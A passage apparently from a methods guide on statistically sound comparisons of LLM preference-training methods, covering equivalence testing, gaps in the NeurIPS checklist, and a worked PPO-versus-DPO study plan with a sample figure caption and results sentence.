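A non-significant result does not by itself show that a gain is negligible. In Li's study, no variant significantly beat DPO after a correction for 19 tests, and Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. But one variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. ORPO's lead is the largest of 19, so it probably overstates the true gain, but that gain could still be more than negligible.

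Li also found that a fault in the training software had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. The standard deviation across these runs was 0, which could be mistaken for perfect reliability. Researchers should check that repeated runs differ before calculating any interval, whether for a difference or for equivalence.

If two methods are equal, the 90% interval for their difference has an 80% chance of fitting inside the equivalence margin only when the margin is at least 2.9 standard errors. Showing equivalence within 1 point therefore requires a standard error of at most about 0.34 points, which few comparisons of training methods achieve.

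### What conference checklists leave out

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. In 2025, they had to state whether they reported error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, authors should explain which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors also had to describe their settings and how they chose them, along with the hardware, memory and running time. Under the guidelines, they should also report compute spent on preliminary or failed experiments. Authors could answer "no" and give a reason.

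The checklist covers all of machine learning, so it has no items specific to learned rewards. It doesn't require authors to give the reward's zero point and scale, say whether the evaluator shares training data with a policy, or name the opponent used to compute a win rate. It also has no separate items for the KL estimator, the rule for choosing checkpoints, or the number of settings tried for each method. A paper could satisfy every item and still plot scores from two different reward models on one axis.

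### A PPO–DPO comparison from plan to caption

Suppose a team wants to know whether PPO or DPO gives better answers when both start from the same model and use the same preference data. The team writes down its plan before training.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | PPO's answers win more than 50% of direct comparisons with DPO's. The smallest win rate that would matter is 53%. |
| Starting point | One 8-billion-parameter model and 50,000 preference pairs, which also train PPO's reward model |
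| Evaluator | A judge model unrelated to the training data or the reward model. It sees each pair in both orders, and ties count as half a win. People also judge 400 pairs. |
| Budget | 200 GPU-hours for each PPO run, including a share of the reward model's training, and 50 for each DPO run |
| Tuning allowance | 25 combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient (or β) for each method, at 30% of full length, then one full run for each of the best three |
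| Seeds | Six new seeds for each method, with the PPO and DPO runs matched in advance |
| Stopping rule | Every run continues to full length and saves ten checkpoints. The team picks the one with the highest win rate over the starting model on 500 selection prompts. A collapsed run still counts. |
| Reporting set | 2,000 prompts that the team has not used for training, tuning or selection |

The short tuning runs rely on Mahadik and colleagues' finding that 20% to 30% of a DPO run can already give useful information about how settings will rank. This is less certain for PPO, so the best three settings get full runs.

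The team bases the number of seeds on pilot runs, in which the win rate had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point lead over 50% takes about four pairs, and the team adds two because its estimate of the variation is rough. The project needs about 4,100 GPU-hours, nearly two thirds of them for tuning.

In the six pairs, PPO wins 53.0%, 56.2%, 51.6%, 55.0%, 57.4% and 53.8% of the comparisons. The mean is 54.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a 95% t interval of 52.3% to 56.7%.

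The figure has three panels. The caption could read:

> PPO and DPO started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same 50,000 preference pairs. Panel (a) plots win rate over the starting model against GPU-hours. Thin lines are single runs, thick lines are means of six runs, and the horizontal line marks 50%. DPO's lines end at 50 GPU-hours, when its training ended. Panel (b) shows PPO's win rate over DPO in six pairs of runs, with the mean and its 95% t interval across pairs. The dashed line marks 53%, the smallest win rate that would matter in practice. Checkpoints were chosen using a separate set of 500 prompts. Panel (c) shows average answer length and KL divergence from the starting model for the checkpoints in (b). KL is in nats per answer, estimated as the average log ratio over four sampled answers per prompt. All panels use the same 2,000 reporting prompts. One judge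 model, independent of both methods, compared every pair of answers in both orders, and ties count as half a win. Each method was tuned over 25 settings.

The results sentence gives the size of the effect, its uncertainty and its cost:

> PPO's answers won 54.5% of comparisons with DPO's (95% interval across six pairs of runs, 52.3% to 56.7%), but PPO used four times as many GPU-hours per run.

The interval excludes 50% but includes values below 53%, so the team can say that this judge prefers PPO but not that the advantage is large enough to matter. If the 90% interval had fallen entirely between 47% and 53%, the team could have called the methods equivalent within its margin. The text should also give the win rate between final checkpoints, the human verdicts on the 400 pairs, and how much the result changes when the team resamples the prompts. If DPO leads in panel (a) at 50 GPU-hours,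 readers with small budgets need to know that. PPO's learned reward and DPO's implicit reward belong in an appendix, in separate panels.

### When the team can afford only one large run

A team with enough compute for a single 70-billion-parameter run can do the six-pair comparison on a small model, then train the large model once with the method the team prefers. The small model's ranking may not hold for the large one. In Li's experiments, SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best of five at 7 billion, although the larger models, unlike the smaller ones, were trained by updating only a small set of added parameters. The settings may not transfer either, so the team should reserve some compute for short tuning runs on the large model.

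The large run then supports a claim about one policy and its starting model:

> At 70 billion parameters, one PPO run produced a policy that won 64% of comparisons with its starting model (95% interval over prompts, 62% to 66%). The comparison with DPO comes from six pairs of 8-billion-parameter runs and has not been tested at 70 billion.

If the team has enough compute for one large run of each method, it can compare the two policies directly. The small runs give a rough idea of how big a lead has to be to suggest a real difference between the methods. If large runs vary as much as the small ones did, two equally good methods would produce a win rate outside 44.5% to 55.5% only about 5% of the time. A single win rate of 54% would therefore be weak evidence that PPO is better.
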